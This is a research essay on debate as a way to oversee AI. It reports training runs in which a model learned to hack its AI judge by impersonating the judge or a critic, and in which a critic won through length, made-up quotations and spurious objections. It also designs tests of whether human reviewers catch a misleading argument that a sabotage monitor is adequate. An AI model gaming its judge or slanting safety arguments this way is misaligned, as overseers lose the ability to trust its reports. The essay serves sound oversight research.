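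When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge. Rewards kept rising while accuracy collapsed and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

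Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two, but that is only about two percentage points. Its lasting reliability matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training, and they prevented it by limiting the critic to 150 words. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, since the reward favoured objecting. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and an extra round of rebuttal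 recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a judge during training, but the domain was about as neutral as possible and the judge was an AI model. Kenton and colleagues warn that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently", because a judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no definite answer. On contested subjects, a model could also learn to tell judges what they want to hear. Testing only untrained debaters will miss much of this, so an evaluation should also include debaters trained or selected to win.

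### A procedure for choosing the questions

Suppose an AI company uses a program to monitor its AI agents for sabotage, and an AI model writes the argument that this monitor is good enough. The company wants to know whether its human reviewers can tell when such an argument is wrong.

The first step is to state the intended use, meaning who will judge, what they will decide and which mistakes matter most. UK AISI wants benchmarks to cover the range of tasks people will use models for, including research advice with no single checkable answer. In this example, reviewers decide whether a monitor catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts, and the most serious mistake is approving a monitor that doesn't. The company sets the 95% standard beforehand, because reviewers who disagree about how much risk is acceptable could otherwise reach different verdicts from the same facts.

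Experimenters can plant thousands of sabotage attempts, run several monitors on them and record what each one catches. This gives them known answers to check reviewers' judgments against, which nobody has for whether a new AI system is safe. The AI making the argument sees all the results, but reviewers see only the ones it cites. A misleading argument might report the catch rate for obvious attempts and leave out the subtle ones. In the neutral twin of this task, reviewers read an argument with the same figures and the same omission, and decide whether a factory scanner catches at least 95% of cracked tiles.

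Next, the experimenters should pilot the questions without AI help, using people who won't serve as judges later. If nearly everyone can guess an answer from the background information, the question is a poor test of how well people judge the AI's argument. If experts who can see all the results disagree on the answer, the question is faulty.

For each question, the experimenters should then ask each reviewer how likely it is that this particular monitor meets the standard and, separately, which answer the reviewer would prefer. A general question about attitudes to AI is a poor substitute, because judges' overall views in the COVID-19 debates hardly predicted which claims they got wrong. Stating a belief may make people reluctant to abandon it, so some randomly chosen reviewers should skip these questions. The experimenters can then check whether answering the questions changed the final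 verdicts.

The questions also need to cross truth with the favoured side and vary whether the AI is right. This takes four kinds of case:

| | AI argues that the monitor passes | AI argues that the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor passes | AI is right | AI is wrong |
| Monitor fails | AI is wrong | AI is right |

Reviewers who hope monitors will pass and reviewers who hope they will fail should each, as a group, judge equal numbers of all four types of case. Anyone who always agrees with the AI, always approves the monitor or always picks the favoured side then scores 50%.

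The experimenters should compare reviewers' scores with four other scores. The last column assumes that, in actual use, the AI argues for the answer it believes and is right 80% of the time. It also assumes that 70% of monitors pass.

| Comparison | Score in the balanced test | Score in actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | Measured | Measured |
| AI alone, asked directly | Measured | 80% |
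| Accepting whatever the AI argues | 50% | 80% |
| Always choosing the favoured side, if that is "pass" | 50% | 70% |

The second and third rows differ in the balanced test because the experimenters tell the AI which answer to defend. It may know the right answer while arguing for the wrong one.

Reviewers can look much better in the balanced test than in actual use. Suppose they are correct in 85% of cases where the AI is right and 55% of cases where it is wrong. They score 70% in the balanced test, 20 points better than deference. In actual use they would score 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 55%, or 79%, one point worse than deference. Out of 100 arguments, they would catch 11 of the 20 wrong ones and reject 12 of the 80 right ones. Such reviewers are still useful if approving a bad monitor is much worse than rechecking a good one, so the experimenters should report both kinds of error as well as the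 overall score.

Even the 55% may be too optimistic. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda points out that an auditor who sees almost nothing but harmless activity may struggle to stay attentive. Errors in a second run of the test should therefore be about as rare as they will be in use. Recchia and colleagues also recommend checking whether a protocol still beats deference as the problems get harder and the models more capable.

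Researchers should settle the analysis plan before the results come in. Two protocols, two domains, two favoured sides and an AI that may be right or wrong give 16 groups of verdicts. If an analyst ran 16 independent tests on noise at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56%. The plan should name the comparison that decides whether the protocol succeeded, and say when the analyst may exclude a judge or a faulty question.

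Confidence ratings are also worth collecting. The UK AISI agenda includes the question of whether giving more weight to confident judges would improve training. In Carro's experiments, 61% of verdicts after a debate were right. Only about a quarter of verdicts were given with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right. On contested subjects, judges may be confident because they already held the belief, so the analyst should check how well confidence predicts accuracy separately for welcome and unwelcome answers.

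Finally, the experimenters should repeat the test in a second domain, such as AI-written reviews of computer code. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends two checks before using debate on new material: whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or simply believes them.

### How many verdicts the test needs

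To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of an experiment needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent verdicts. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 353 per arm, or 706 in total. Telling 60% from 80% takes only about 78 per arm.

Testing whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between neutral and contested domains takes more verdicts than testing for the advantage itself. Suppose debate beats consultancy by 15 points on neutral questions and by 5 points on contested ones. The 10-point difference between those advantages is an interaction. With a fixed total number of verdicts, each advantage is estimated from only half of them, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one advantage from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting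 a 10-point interaction therefore takes about four times as many verdicts as detecting a 10-point difference between debate and consultancy, or about 2,800 in total.

Existing experiments are much smaller than this. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to test whether the effect of prior belief differed between their five protocols, assuming a "medium" effect. When verdicts are either right or wrong, a medium effect means that the accuracy gap between people with right and wrong beliefs typically differs from its average across the protocols by about 25 percentage points. Their final sample of 507 people was enough to detect differences of about 16 points, so they could easily have missed smaller ones that still mattered.

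Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They found an effect when they pooled four persuasive styles, but none of the four estimates, which ranged from 7 to 11 points, was significant alone. They had planned for only about 80 people per style.

Asking each reviewer for several verdicts helps, but verdicts from the same person are not independent. If each reviewer gives 20 verdicts with a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs almost twice as many verdicts as it would if they were independent, by the formula given earlier for related forecasting questions. Detecting the 10-point interaction would take about 275 reviewers if each worked with one protocol in one domain. If each instead worked with both protocols in both domains, differences in their overall accuracy would cancel out, and about 140 might be enough. However, reviewers who had just read a debate might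 treat the next consultant with more suspicion.

Few companies have even 140 people qualified to review safety arguments. A practical compromise is to test the interaction on lay judges with simplified cases, and run a smaller experiment with qualified reviewers to look for differences of 20 points or more. This assumes that beliefs affect lay judges' and experts' verdicts in much the same way, which the smaller experiment could check only roughly.

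### Whether judging skill carries over between domains

A company that tests reviewers on cracked tiles needs to know whether those who do well will also do well on sabotage monitors. The experiments discussed so far provide only indirect evidence about this.

Some evidence suggests that part of the skill is general. In Hubeny's studies, reflective thinkers were better judges of both political headlines and vaccine statements, and numeracy helped Stagnaro's participants with both welcome and unwelcome results. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how well people resisted belief bias. They also suggest that judges might improve with training or practice.

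Other results show that an advantage can shrink when the subject changes. In Gustafsson's first experiment, numerate people's lead was less than half as large on the contested subject as on the neutral one, so testing only the neutral subject would have greatly overstated their lead on the contested one.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, because accuracy on those was within 0.8 points of accuracy on the debated questions. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −15 to +13 points, so a large loss of accuracy is still possible. The related questions also concerned the same technology as the debated ones.

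A protocol that succeeds in one setting may also fail in another. Debate's success, for example, often didn't carry over to settings where AI judges could see the source text. Buhl and colleagues warn that checking human judgement in mathematics may reveal little about subjects where nobody can verify the answer. For those subjects, they suggest at least looking for known biases, and perhaps letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong. A test on contested questions could help identify those kinds of claim.

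A direct test of transfer would have the same reviewers judge many questions in both domains and check whether the most skilled in one were also the most skilled in the other. Short tests make transfer look weaker than it is. Suppose reviewers' true accuracy averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 verdicts per domain, luck adds random error with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points to each score. The correlation between scores in the two domains would then be only about 0.37, even if every reviewer were equally skilled in both. With 80 verdicts per domain, it would be about 0.70.
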